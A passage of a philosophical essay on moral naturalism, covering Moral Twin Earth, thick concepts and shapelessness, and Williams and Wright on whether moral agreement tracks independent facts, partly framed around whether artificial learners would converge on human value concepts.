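The comparison with health is weakest on the most important point, which is whether there is a common standard. Doctors disagree about many things, but hardly anyone disputes that death and disability are bad for health. It is less clear what the equivalent standard would be for goodness. Bloomfield says that childhood abuse can make it harder for people to flourish morally. Few would deny that abuse damages children, but "flourishing morally" is already an evaluative phrase. A tyrant may sleep well, have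 many friends and live to ninety. To count him as unhealthy in the relevant sense, we need a standard of proper human functioning that medicine alone doesn't supply.

### Moral Twin Earth

The most influential objection to Boyd concerns his account of reference. It borrows a thought experiment from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks, tastes and behaves like water. People there call it "water". Putnam concluded that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, because different substances regulate the two words.

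In a story that Holland later adapted, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons changed the subject of the Twin Earth thought experiment from a liquid to morality. People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" as we do, to praise, blame and decide what to do, and they give these judgements great weight. But suppose that our use of "good" follows one property, roughly producing the most happiness overall, while theirs follows another, roughly conforming to a principle everyone could adopt. An Earthling says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth disagrees.

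| | "Water" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|
| What regulates the word on Earth | H2O | Producing the most happiness |
| What regulates it on the other planet | XYZ | Conforming to a universal principle |
| What follows on a causal theory | The two words refer to different things | The two words refer to different things |
| What Horgan and Timmons find natural to say | The speakers mean different things | The speakers disagree about what is good |

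The last row is the objection. If "good" worked like "water", the Earthling and the visitor could both be right, and they could settle the matter by noticing that they were using one word for two things. Horgan and Timmons think this obviously would settle nothing. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), they use a similar story about Martians to accuse Boyd's theory of chauvinism, meaning that it ties the meaning of "good" too closely to whatever standards humans happen to have. They also suggest that such cases occur on Earth. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether the state may tax people to pay for schools and welfare. Both were careful thinkers, and more reflection seemed unlikely to bring them to agree. If different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they had been talking past each other.

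The argument is meant to refute only the claim that each moral word refers to the one natural property that regulates people's use of it. It gives no reason to doubt that human goods support one another, or that there are facts about which acts promote them. Even on Moral Twin Earth, each community could be right about its own property, and neither property would depend on anyone's opinion of it. The naturalist would have to give up the claim that everyone who argues about goodness is arguing about the same thing.

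Bloomfield (2003) replies in *The Rules of "Goodness"* that the trouble comes from taking "water" as the model. He imagines a Medical Twin Earth where people keep their houses cold because they believe that warmth weakens the heart. If their bodies differ from ours, both planets may be right about what is healthy for them. If their bodies are the same, at least one planet is wrong, and we can find out which by comparing patients. Either way, nobody concludes that the two sides mean different things by "healthy". He would treat goodness similarly. Perhaps the people of Moral Twin Earth are natural hermits who do best when left alone, and their morality suits them as ours suits us. If they are like us, we should see which system leads to happier and more fulfilling lives.

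That test would satisfy an Earthling who already thinks that goodness is a matter of happiness. The visitor could accept every result and still say that killing the innocent person was wrong. Bloomfield allows for disagreement about how to do the research, and he is surely right that such a dispute wouldn't make us doubt that health is real. But his reply assumes that the inhabitants of both planets are asking about human flourishing, which is part of what is in question in the thought experiment.

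### Whether the two planets must mean the same thing

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen says that Horgan and Timmons quote one condition in Boyd's definition of reference but make little use of it. For "good" to refer to goodness, people's use of the word must put them in a position to learn more about goodness as they go on reasoning. Väyrynen asks what would happen on Earth and Moral Twin Earth in the long run.

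Suppose first that people on the two planets would come to agree once they reasoned further and got rid of their biases. Then the same property very probably regulated both words from the start, and Boyd can say that their disagreement was real. He interprets past disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings this way.

Suppose instead that they would never agree, even without bias or bad luck. Then at most one of them is getting closer to the truth about goodness, and there must be a reason the other isn't. Its word "good" may have a different role in people's lives, it may have started with too many false beliefs, or its methods of reasoning may not be reliable about goodness. In each case, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer clear that the two words stand for the same property. Horgan and Timmons's objection rests on the intuition that they clearly do.

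This considerably weakens the objection to Boyd, but it gives little reason to hope that all careful inquirers will end up with our concept of goodness. If the two planets never agree, each may be learning about a different property. We would say that the visitors had become experts on "quoodness", to use Väyrynen's example, and they could say the same about us.

Others have questioned whether a real disagreement requires a shared meaning. Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, reports that his own intuitions go against the argument, since he thinks that the moral words on the two planets refer to different properties and that the two peoples can still disagree morally. He also doubts that anyone's intuitions about the case are reliable. Putnam changed one substance and described the change without using any theory of meaning. In the moral version, several properties that we care about deeply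 change at once, and the story uses a technical phrase, "causally regulated", from the theory being tested.

However, Geirsson argues that Boyd's theory fails for ordinary kinds as well. He says that, on this theory, if explorers found reptiles that looked exactly like tigers, we would have to call them tigers, because they would also have the features that regulate our use of "tiger". This objection may fail, because Boyd's definition includes deference to experts and a tendency for our statements to become more accurate. Once zoologists had examined the animals, people who deferred to them would stop calling the reptiles tigers. Surface features may guide our first uses of a word without determining what it refers to.

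Edward Elliott and Jessica Isserow develop the point about disagreement in *Moral Kombat*. They defend analytic naturalism, which is related to Boyd's view and holds that moral words get their meaning from people's shared moral outlook. The word "obligatory", for example, refers to whatever best fits the role that obligation has in that outlook. If people on two planets have different outlooks, their moral words may well refer to different properties. Elliott and Isserow accept this but argue that it doesn't matter.

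In one of their examples, Kano expects a match to begin when it next rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and announces that the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both remarks could be true, but she is obviously disagreeing with him, because she expects the wind to carry the clouds away.

Suppose Sonya comes from Earth and Kano from a planet with a different morality. She says giving to charity is obligatory, and he says it isn't. Each speaks truly in their own sense of "obligatory". But Sonya also believes there are usually weighty reasons to give to charity that have nothing to do with self-interest, and Kano believes there aren't. They can state these beliefs without moral words specific to either planet, so they do disagree, and about something close to what they thought they were arguing about.

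This explains why the conversation feels like an argument, but only by moving the disagreement from obligation to reasons, and a critic can ask whether people on the two planets mean the same thing by "reason". If their notions of a weighty reason differed as their notions of obligation do, the puzzle would return. A naturalist can either say that every community shares some very general notion, such as what one ought to do all things considered, or accept that some apparent disagreements have no common subject.

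David Brink offers a different repair. As *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes his view, moral words refer to whatever complex natural properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. The paper objects that this commits Brink to an anti-realist account of truth, which would be odd for a moral realist. His view would also move back toward the response-dependent view if what counts as a justification depends on what other people would accept.

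### Cases with only one judge

Neil Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* contains a version of the objection that doesn't mention disagreement. In the first of its two stories, an astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. The astronaut says no. The nurse explains that there are two planets much like Earth. On one, total happiness regulates moral words, and on the other, respect for persons does. The crash may have damaged the astronaut's moral judgement, so nobody can tell from the answer which planet the astronaut is from. Investigators later find that the spaceship came from the planet where happiness regulates moral words.

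An astronaut who learned that she came from a planet with XYZ instead of H2O, and that the crash had scrambled her memory of chemistry, would accept that water is XYZ. But it would be strange for her to conclude that it is right to push the man from facts about what regulates the use of "right" on her home planet.

In the second story, we discover that prejudices about race, sex and class have shaped the use of the word "right" more than anything else in human history, and that the concern for equality of the last few centuries was a brief exception. On a simple causal theory, racism would then be right. Sinhababu says that he would sooner change his mind about the chemistry of water than accept this.

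Boyd can answer the second story with his condition about learning. Prejudice may have influenced how people used the word without helping them find anything out, and only influences that help people find things out count for reference. But this answer would be hard to apply without already having a view about which historical changes were discoveries and which were corruptions. The same difficulty arose with informed responses, where a learner had to distinguish better understanding from the effects of something like a drug. The first story is harder for Boyd, because Sinhababu stipulates that people on both planets have been debating thoughtfully for thousands of years.

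### Reference magnetism and Williamson's realism

Some philosophers think that the world helps to determine what our words mean. Suppose a child has applied the word "wolf" to forty wolves and one large dog. Her use fits "wolf or that particular dog" better than "wolf", but we would say that she means wolves and made one mistake. Wolves form a more natural group than wolves plus one dog, and according to reference magnetism, words tend to refer to natural groups even when people's use doesn't fit them exactly. In the Moral Twin Earth case, one moral property may be so much more natural than its rivals that both planets' moral words refer to it. Speakers on the two planets would then disagree, and at least one group would be making mistakes.

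Goodness could be a natural kind only if some moral property stands out from similar properties. A cluster of properties with vague boundaries that depends on the needs of one species is not an obvious candidate, since there are presumably many similar clusters that give slightly more weight to happiness or slightly less to fairness. If such a property did exist, it would greatly help the convergence argument, because whatever made it stand out might also lead very different learners to it.

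Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends a realism that relies less on goodness being a natural kind. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) calls this realism "cheap" because ordinary views about properties and knowledge easily imply that people often say true things about value and often know them. Williamson discusses an argument by Sharon Street about communities whose evaluative words pick out different properties. He replies that both communities may be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that they can still argue about whose distinction is more natural.

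Justin Clarke-Doane accepts all of this but thinks it leaves out what people wanted from realism. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" stands for the property that the other community's word picks out. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on. Learning that our word "ought" refers to the first property wouldn't help her, because facts about what words mean don't settle whether to kill.

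Magnetism doesn't help with this problem either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community happens to like foods that contain a certain chemical element, so its word picks out a more natural property. We wouldn't conclude that this community has better taste.

A realist could reply that knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is one more fact, it will have a twin too, and if it is a commitment, then the commitment, rather than the knowledge, settles what to do. This argument doesn't challenge Boyd's cluster as social science. But it does challenge the hope that if moral truths are facts about the world, a sufficiently intelligent AI will discover them and behave well as a result, since the AI could discover them without acting on them.

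### What surveys of speakers can and cannot settle

Much of this debate depends on a contrast between two supposedly obvious intuitions, that XYZ is not water and that the two planets disagree about goodness. The first is less widespread than philosophers assumed. In the first experiment in *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some read about a liquid, a metal or an animal that seemed just like water, gold or a tiger but had a different inner nature. They then chose between three statements: that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that in one sense it was but in another it ultimately was not.

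| Case | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Only a quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer about water. When the liquid also looked different from water, 81% said that it was not water, so appearance mattered to them. In a further experiment with 456 people, participants were more willing to count the lookalikes as members of the kind when a town's regulations were at issue than when students needed samples for a science test. The same effect of context appeared in an experiment that used genetically modified salmon instead of science fiction. Its participants were 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

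Tobia and colleagues think people most likely have two criteria for natural kinds, one based on inner structure and one on appearance and use. They recognise other possibilities, such as a single criterion that weighs both. Either way, the contrast that Horgan and Timmons rely on looks less sharp. If "water" can have a sense in which XYZ counts as water, "good" might have one sense tied to its role in praise and decision and another tied to an underlying property. The disagreement between planets would then concern the first sense, and Boyd's theory would apply to the second. This is only a possibility, since Tobia and colleagues did not ask participants about "good".

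In other surveys, researchers have asked people directly whether moral truths are objective. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright found that people mostly favoured answers implying that moral truths are not objective. If that is how people think, it counts against the claim that realism is part of common sense. It counts less against Boyd, because on his theory people can refer to a kind even when they are quite mistaken about it, just as sailors who thought whales were fish still referred to whales.

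Surveys of this sort are evidence about concepts: they can show which cases people group together, which features they rely on, and whether they would defer to an expert. On some response-dependent views, they can also be evidence about goodness itself, because what people would say or feel is part of what makes a thing good. But if goodness is a natural kind, a survey of opinions cannot establish what it is. XYZ would have had the same molecules even if every participant had called it water. Doctors, economists and anthropologists would have to study whether friendship, health and control over one's life support one another, and they could find that these goods conflict more often than Boyd supposed.

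### What the convergence argument would gain

A learner could have detailed records of what people in thousands of towns eat, how often they fall ill, whom they visit and how they settle disputes, but no record of anyone's praise or blame. If Boyd is right that human goods tend to occur together, the learner will notice the pattern. It would then have a practical reason to represent the cluster, because it could predict many facts about a town from a few. It has the same reason to represent wolves or gold, and step 4 of the convergence argument depends on its having such a reason.

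This would weaken the objection to step 4. Its second premise was that a learner has to model the people whose responses settle the cases. The learner in this example still has to model people, because the goods are human goods, but it doesn't need to know what people condemn.

The gain is limited to learners with the right interests. Boyd ties natural kinds to the explanations and predictions we want to make, and a system that designs proteins or forecasts the weather doesn't need a cluster of human goods. Bloomfield's view adds a further restriction, because if what is good differs between species, the learner might find one cluster for people, another for wolves and perhaps others for creatures unlike either, and nothing in the data would make the human cluster especially important.

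Even a learner that studied only people would find other clusters. In a police state, fear, isolation, poverty and mistrust also reinforce each other. People who are afraid of informers stop confiding in their neighbours, isolated people find it hard to resist, and the lack of resistance allows the informers to keep working. This cluster has a mechanism, is useful for prediction, and fits Boyd's definition of a natural kind as well as the cluster containing friendship and health does. A learner could represent both clusters accurately and have no reason to call either of them good. On Boyd's theory of reference, "good" stands for whichever cluster regulates people's use of the word. But then the learner has to study how people use the word, and they use it largely to express approval.

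## Thick concepts and whether they have a pattern an outsider can learn

The word "good" gives a learner few clues, because people call almost anything good. Thick concepts such as cruelty look more promising, because an act can hardly be cruel unless it has something to do with suffering. A learner might start with suffering and work out the rest by comparing examples, but philosophers disagree about how much it could learn this way. Their dispute began over whether we can split the meaning of "cruel" into a description and an attitude.

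R. M. Hare, who thought that moral language mainly serves to commend and condemn, believed that we can separate a thick concept's description from its evaluation. On the simplest version of his view, an act is cruel if and only if it has a certain descriptive feature D and is bad because it has D. D determines which acts the word covers, and calling them bad evaluates them. Hare thought that we can sometimes use such a word only to describe. Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality can call her aunt "chaste" with audible quotation marks, and her friends will know how the aunt behaves without thinking that the speaker admires it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Hare also believed that an outsider who didn't share the attitude could apply such a word to new cases by noticing how they resembled old ones.

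Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, discusses Väyrynen's more radical proposal that the attitude is not part of the word's meaning. Suppose two prudes are arguing about whether a Madonna concert was lewd. A third person, who sees nothing wrong with sexual display, hesitates to say that it wasn't lewd, because he would sound as if he thought lewd things are bad. Denying a sentence normally cancels what it means, but here the suggestion of badness survives, so Väyrynen concludes that people convey it by using the word, although the word doesn't literally mean it. Kirchin borrows Debbie Roberts's reply that a sceptic about morality might hesitate over "morally good" in the same way, and hardly anyone would conclude that "morally good" isn't evaluative.

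A learner could leave this question open, but it needs to know whether any description picks out the acts that people correctly call cruel, even if that description isn't part of the word's meaning.

### Why supervenience does not guarantee a pattern

McDowell thought there might be no such description. His argument, in a 1981 paper aimed at Hare and Mackie, starts from supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. If one of two remarks is cruel and the other isn't, they must also differ in some other way, such as the tone of voice or who was listening.

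Supervenience requires only that each cruel act differ in some non-evaluative way from each act that isn't cruel. That difference could vary from case to case, so cruel acts need not all share a non-evaluative feature. In Margaret Little's example, a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of someone who is easily hurt or leaving a friend off the guest list for a party, but the pain a doctor causes during a spinal tap isn't cruel. McDowell says, in a passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, that understanding why such cases belong together "may essentially require understanding the supervening term", which here is "cruel".

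The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If we could split "cruel" into an attitude and a description that covers exactly the cruel acts, then someone could learn which acts are cruel without understanding why people condemn them.
2. Nobody could learn this well enough to judge new cases.
3. So we cannot split "cruel" in this way.

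If McDowell's argument works, it rules out more than a definition of cruelty in non-evaluative terms. It also rules out any non-evaluative description that coincides with cruelty but that only research could reveal, as research revealed that water is H2O.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, and McDowell gave it little direct support, saying only that he was removing a prejudice. Hare denied the step. Shapelessness, the thesis that cruel acts share no similarity we can state in non-evaluative terms, would explain why the outsider fails, but only someone who accepts that she fails needs an explanation.

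### No pattern, or one that is too hard to find

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that if the outsider fails, there may be no pattern for her to find, or there may be one that she is very unlikely to find without making evaluations of her own. Shapelessness is the claim that there is no pattern. Her failure doesn't establish this claim, because some ways of splitting thick concepts also predict that she will fail.

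Simon Blackburn describes a group of people who say "fat" with a sneer. They don't sneer at Luciano Pavarotti, because his other qualities are far from contemptible. Everyone they sneer at is fat, but an outsider who knows who is fat can't predict whom they will sneer at. The sneering use of the word can be cleanly separated into a description and an attitude, and the attitude helps determine whom the word applies to.

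Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest another kind of split. On their account, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain features that make any distribution good. The word doesn't specify which features these are. Finding out requires judging what makes distributions good, which the outsider doesn't do. There may still be a non-evaluative pattern, and a very lucky outsider could guess it.

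Roberts concludes that philosophers who think thick concepts can't be split must accept both that these concepts are shapeless and that calling someone tactful is already an evaluation, whether or not tact is a good thing on that occasion. Her examples of tact make shapelessness easier to believe. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it is tactful if she was about to make an embarrassing mistake.

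Roberts also argues that if tact is shapeless, two acts could be exactly alike in themselves although only one is tactful, because their surroundings differ. She thinks that no limited set of surroundings is certain to include everything relevant, and that the same verdict would be guaranteed only if the whole worlds containing the acts were alike. A learner given a detailed description of each act could therefore lack the fact that determines whether it is tactful.

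### How many ways there are of being kind

Kirchin gives an example of how an outsider might go wrong. It can be cruel to refuse to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants some. If her teeth are at risk, refusing can be kind. If someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, it may be kinder to share after all. An outsider could follow a local around and list the non-evaluative features of everything the local calls kind. Even if the list fits every case so far, the outsider can't use it to work out whether a new feature matters in the next case. Kirchin calls this outrunning, because the concept goes beyond any description of past cases.

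But Kirchin doubts that the example proves much. If there were only 20,005 ways of being kind, a patient outsider could write them all down. A complete list would be impossible only if there were infinitely many ways of being kind, not just infinitely many kind acts. A few variations on a story about chocolate don't show that there are. Kirchin thinks that philosophers who find the story conclusive have assumed what they set out to prove, that no description could capture kindness.

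Kirchin defends a more modest argument. Even an outsider with a complete list of descriptions for "kind" could never know that it was complete, so she ought to be nervous about every new case. But ordinary speakers apply "kind" to new situations with some confidence, which suggests that they aren't relying on such a list. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because people may be following a descriptive pattern that they can't put into words, much as they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

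### The argument from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be a pattern. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they use a case much like the chocolate. We learn that someone broke a promise and think that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we change them back. Each new judgement responds to new descriptive information. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their argument for a pattern:

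1. People are finite, so they learn a word from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that they have picked up something that the old and new cases share.
4. So the cases that fall under the word have something in common, however complicated it is.

The common feature may be disjunctive, that is, of the form "this or that or the other". Wittgenstein observed that no single feature unites all games. Some have winners, others need skill, and others are simply fun. Jackson and his colleagues would answer that every game still has at least one feature from such a list. But any collection of acts shares the trivial feature of being one of the acts in that collection, so a genuine pattern has to cover acts that nobody has yet considered.

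They add that words apply to things because of how those things are. If cruel acts shared no pattern at the non-evaluative level, it would be incredible that we apply one word so consistently to them and to nothing else.

Tsu isn't convinced by the second point. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry, yet people use the word consistently. Whether the two count as similar depends on which similarities one cares about, and Jackson and his colleagues don't say which ones they mean.

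Tsu collects several replies to the argument from learning. One appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds. This suggests that people learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that learning a word means learning a definition, but a weaker reason to doubt that there is a pattern, because closeness to typical examples is itself a pattern if one can measure it without evaluating anything. One can presumably do this for "bird", but for "cruel" one would have to decide whether leaving a friend off the guest list is closer to kicking a dog or to leaving milk off the shopping list, and the answer seems to depend on seeing what was bad about the first two.

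The most interesting reply is that the pattern lies in the people who use the word. Suppose a grown man puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. Tsu says a Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner might have no idea why it counts as that. The foreigner could watch several such performances, notice what they had in common, and still not know what else would count as pious. A Chinese child can learn the concept from a few examples because she already shares much of her community's sense of what matters. Similarly, people who react alike can agree on which new acts to call "cruel", even if the acts have nothing in common apart from those reactions.

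This reply accepts that finite learners need something to learn from, and it explains where they get it. Finite learning is therefore evidence of a pattern in acts and people taken together, not in the acts alone.

### Whether shapelessness is special to value

Väyrynen argues that very little would follow if defenders of shapelessness were right that nobody can say what cruel acts have in common without using "cruel" or a similar word. It is just as hard to say what painful things have in common without using "painful", and philosophers have been no more successful at defining "horse" or "red" in other terms. Biologists who study the form of organisms face a similar difficulty. A structure may develop normally after they disable one of the genes involved, yet the loss of a few cells may disrupt it badly, so it may be impossible to describe in terms of genes and molecules what all such structures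 share. None of these concepts is evaluative. Failure to find a paraphrase shows at most that we can't reduce cruelty to something else.

Roberts had anticipated part of this. Animals may have no common feature at the level of molecules, but they all share the property of being animals, which isn't evaluative, whereas cruel acts share the property of being cruel, which is evaluative. Väyrynen would say that this assumes "cruel" is evaluative. It may well be, but the difficulty of finding a paraphrase isn't evidence that it is.

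He also thinks that differences in context explain some of the apparent disorder. An old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee, but "old" is not mysterious, because each context sets its own standard. "Selfish" may work similarly. Once the context settles how much of other people's happiness a person may sacrifice for their own, all selfish acts share the property of exceeding that limit. There would then be a pattern to learn, though a learner would have to discover how the limit changes from one context to another.

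Väyrynen's argument gives us reason to think that "cruel" can be learned without a definition, as children learn "horse". It gives less support to the convergence argument, because any learner that studies animals has a reason to group horses together. Painful things, by contrast, belong together because of what they do to creatures that feel pain, and red things, on the traditional view of colour, because of how they look. If cruelty is like pain in this respect, it can be an ordinary category and still be hard to find for a learner that ignores the creatures that respond to it.

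### What a successful classifier would show

Three claims are easy to confuse in this debate:

- **No pattern.** Nothing that we can state without evaluating unites the cruel acts, however long the statement.
- **A complex pattern.** Something does unite them, but it is too complicated for anyone to state.
- **A pattern with reactions.** Something unites them only if facts about how people react are among the features.

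The simpler response-dependent theories imply that there is a pattern in people's reactions. "Most people would disapprove of it" is a psychological claim that someone can make without disapproving of anything. But on McDowell's merit version, a cruel act has to deserve the reaction, so a complete record of people's reactions might still not supply a pattern.

Suppose engineers train a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on 10,000 short descriptions of acts that people have marked as cruel or not cruel. The descriptions contain no words such as "heartless" and never mention what onlookers felt. The classifier then correctly labels 990 of 1,000 new descriptions from the same source.

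This would be a useful program, but the result is compatible with all three claims. Perhaps most cruel acts in the collection involve somebody laughing at a person in tears, and the program detects laughter and tears. Roberts allows that a thick concept may have a rough non-evaluative description like this, which fits most cases but not all. Besides, some rule will separate any finite set of cases, if only by listing them. The claim that there is no pattern concerns every possible case, so success on familiar cases cannot refute it.

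A harder test would use acts unlike any in the training set, such as a friend laughing to cheer up someone who is crying, or a nurse calmly saying nothing to a patient in pain. The engineers could also train a second program on the same descriptions and on records of how people reacted to the acts, then compare the two programs.

| Result | No pattern | Complex pattern | Pattern with reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
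| Both programs succeed only on familiar kinds of case | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The program without reactions succeeds on unfamiliar kinds | Less likely | More likely | Less likely, unless the program has modelled the reactions |
| Only the program with reactions succeeds on unfamiliar kinds | Less likely | Possible | More likely |

A program's failure to learn the pattern would not settle the question, because a larger program or better examples might succeed. Even the second row is open to dispute. A human judge is also a physical system that turns sights and sounds into verdicts, so some process leads from non-evaluative inputs to the word "cruel" in every competent speaker. McDowell could accept this. He doubted that the acts would look like a group to anyone without the evaluative outlook, and he could say that a successful program had acquired something like that outlook.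 To check, researchers would have to examine how the program reached its answers, as some have begun to do with language models.

A complex pattern would also help the convergence argument only a little. If the pattern in cruel acts were enormously long and useful only for predicting when people say "cruel", a learner who didn't care what people say would have no reason to find it.

### The sympathetic outsider

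McDowell's outsider doesn't understand the evaluative outlook at all, unlike real anthropologists, who understand outlooks they don't share. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 and doubted that ethical opinions would converge as scientific ones do. He thought that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of a community's concept. To apply "chaste" to new cases, she imagines caring about what the community cares about, but she doesn't have to admire chastity herself.

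Kirchin distinguishes appreciating an evaluation from sharing it. He imagines an anthropologist who meets a group with a concept she calls "schmaboo", which is something like taboo, except that it doesn't apply after dark and the penalty is death. She would never use the concept in earnest, but she can make sense of it by starting from her own ideas of taboo, blame and acceptable limits and working out where the group's idea differs. Kirchin doubts that she could do this if all her concepts were like "table" and "chair". On his account, an outsider can understand the concept without sharing the community's evaluation, but she needs some evaluative concepts of her own.

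If so, a learner can apply "cruel" correctly without condemning cruelty. This fits the objection to step 4, which requires the learner to model the people whose responses settle the cases but not to share their responses.

The anthropologist is most likely to need help with hard cases. Suppose a village that prizes chastity has never considered whether a married woman who sends affectionate messages to a stranger abroad is still chaste. If the anthropologist has learned that the villagers care mainly about faithfulness, she may predict that they will say no. If she has learned that they care mainly about public reputation, she may predict that a secret correspondence won't trouble them. If everything she has seen fits both interpretations, she has to ask the villagers.

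Villagers also consult each other about hard cases, so needing advice doesn't by itself make the anthropologist an outsider. But she and the villagers can make different kinds of mistake. She is predicting what the villagers would say, and she is wrong if they think it over and say something else. A villager who calls a woman unchaste is making a claim about that woman, and can go on defending it when the neighbours disagree. If the villager persuades them, the anthropologist will have to revise her account of the concept.

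The anthropologist therefore depends on the villagers more under some versions of response-dependence than others. If their actual reactions determine what is chaste, she has no higher authority to consult. On the merit version, where what is chaste is whatever merits those reactions, their answers are only evidence.

An anthropologist who keeps raising hard cases may also change how the villagers use "chaste." Williams imagined a society that uses thick concepts without reflecting on them, and argued that its members might lose some of those concepts once they began to ask whether these were a good way to judge people. The anthropologist's questions encourage that sort of reflection.

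## When agreement is evidence of something independent of the judges

The villagers mostly agree about who is chaste, and an anthropologist who has learned their concept will mostly agree with them. According to the convergence argument, agreement between learners is a sign that they have found something in the world. But agreement can have other causes. Two clocks may show the same time because both are right, because the same power cut stopped both, or because someone set one by the other.

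### Williams on science and ethics

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams thought that science and ethics differ in how we would explain agreement, whether or not people actually agree. If scientists all came to accept one theory, the best explanation might be that the theory describes how things are. People might also come to share one ethical outlook, he thought, but the explanation would have to be different, perhaps that one way of life had spread through trade or conquest.

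Williams allowed that people can know things by using ethical concepts. Someone who sees that a die has come up six knows it partly because, if it had come up four, she would have believed that instead. The villagers can meet this condition. If they call a woman unchaste and then learn that the story about her was false, they take it back. Their agreement responds to facts about how people in the village behave but, in his view, not to any fact about whether chastity is a good standard for judging people.

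Richard Rorty had objected that "how things are" explains nothing. If we describe the world in terms of what we already believe, we can say that grass causes our beliefs about grass, which is true but uninformative. If we try to talk about the world before anyone has described it, we have nothing to say. Williams replied that we can describe the world using only those of our beliefs that depend least on our own point of view. He called the result the absolute conception of the world. Any investigators might arrive at it, "even if they were very different from us". It includes mass and electric charge but not green, because some competent observers would have no such concept, although we can still know that grass is green.

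Step 4 of the convergence argument requires that very different learners would reach the same concepts of value. Williams thought that value concepts are further from meeting this requirement than colour concepts are. Once we learn how light and eyes produce colour experience, we can see why colour vision reliably helps us find our way around the physical world, and we go on calling grass green. A similar explanation of the village's ideas about chastity would show how they help people find their way around the village's social life, but almost any set of ideas does this for some society. A villager with doubts wants to know whether hers is a good way to live compared with others, and she can't learn that from an explanation of where her ideas came from.

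Williams left open one possibility, that facts about human needs and motives might show which ethical life is best for people, much as Bloomfield hopes. He thought the project made sense but would probably fail, because those facts leave too many options. Every ethical life restricts killing and lying, for example, but the restrictions take very different forms.

### Whether the absolute conception is clear

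It is hard to say what belongs in the absolute conception. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, from the Gifford Lectures, Hilary Putnam points out that heat is a traditional secondary quality, yet physicists identified it with temperature, which they use in their most basic theories. He thinks green may be similar. On one account, a surface is green if it reflects very little red light compared with light of other colours. This is a relation between the surface and light that doesn't involve people.

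If Putnam is right, colour belongs with shape and mass, but this does not support the same conclusion about ethics. Putnam himself says that valuation does not arise from an organ like the eye, and that nobody needs an elaborate metaphysics to see this.

A more serious problem is that explaining scientific agreement by saying that physicists' beliefs fit the world assumes that they have beliefs and that those beliefs are about something. A complete physics could predict the sounds physicists make and the marks they write, but "belief" and "about" are not terms of physics. The explanation would therefore have to come from outside the absolute conception. Williams accepted part of this, saying that the absolute conception would help explain such things to us, though not necessarily to alien investigators. Putnam asks whether there is then an absolute conception only from our own perspective.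 Heal (2009), in *Ethics and the Absolute Conception*, also found Williams's case "importantly unclear and incomplete".

However, we can ask what explains a particular agreement without first classifying every concept as absolute or local. Crispin Wright has proposed several tests that help answer this question.

### Do judgements track the facts or determine them?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The gods love all and only the pious acts in either case, so this match doesn't show whether the piety explains the love or the love explains the piety. Wright asks the same question about human judgements made in good conditions.

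The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how he makes the question precise. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark. If something is red if and only if people would judge it red in good light, then the chameleon isn't red, because it will turn green when someone switches on the light. Wright therefore puts the conditions first:

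If conditions C hold, then (x is red if and only if S judges that x is red).

This avoids the false result, at the price of saying nothing about chameleons in the dark. Judgements determine the colour if the formula passes four checks:

- We can know that it is true just by understanding the concept.
- C does not amount to "whatever it takes" to judge correctly.
- C assumes nothing about what colour the object is.
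- Nothing else explains the match better. People are extremely reliable about their own pains, for instance, but that is because they feel them, not because their judgements put them in pain.

Wright thinks that red passes, but shape does not. A square table top looks like a trapezium from most chairs, so a good judge has to walk around it. C must then require that the table keep its shape in the meantime, which assumes that it already has one. Several people could avoid this assumption by looking from different sides at the same moment, but measurements with a ruler would still override their judgements. As with Yates's square, only experience shows that looks and measurements usually match. Judgements of shape therefore track the facts.

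### Faulty cameras and frozen ponds

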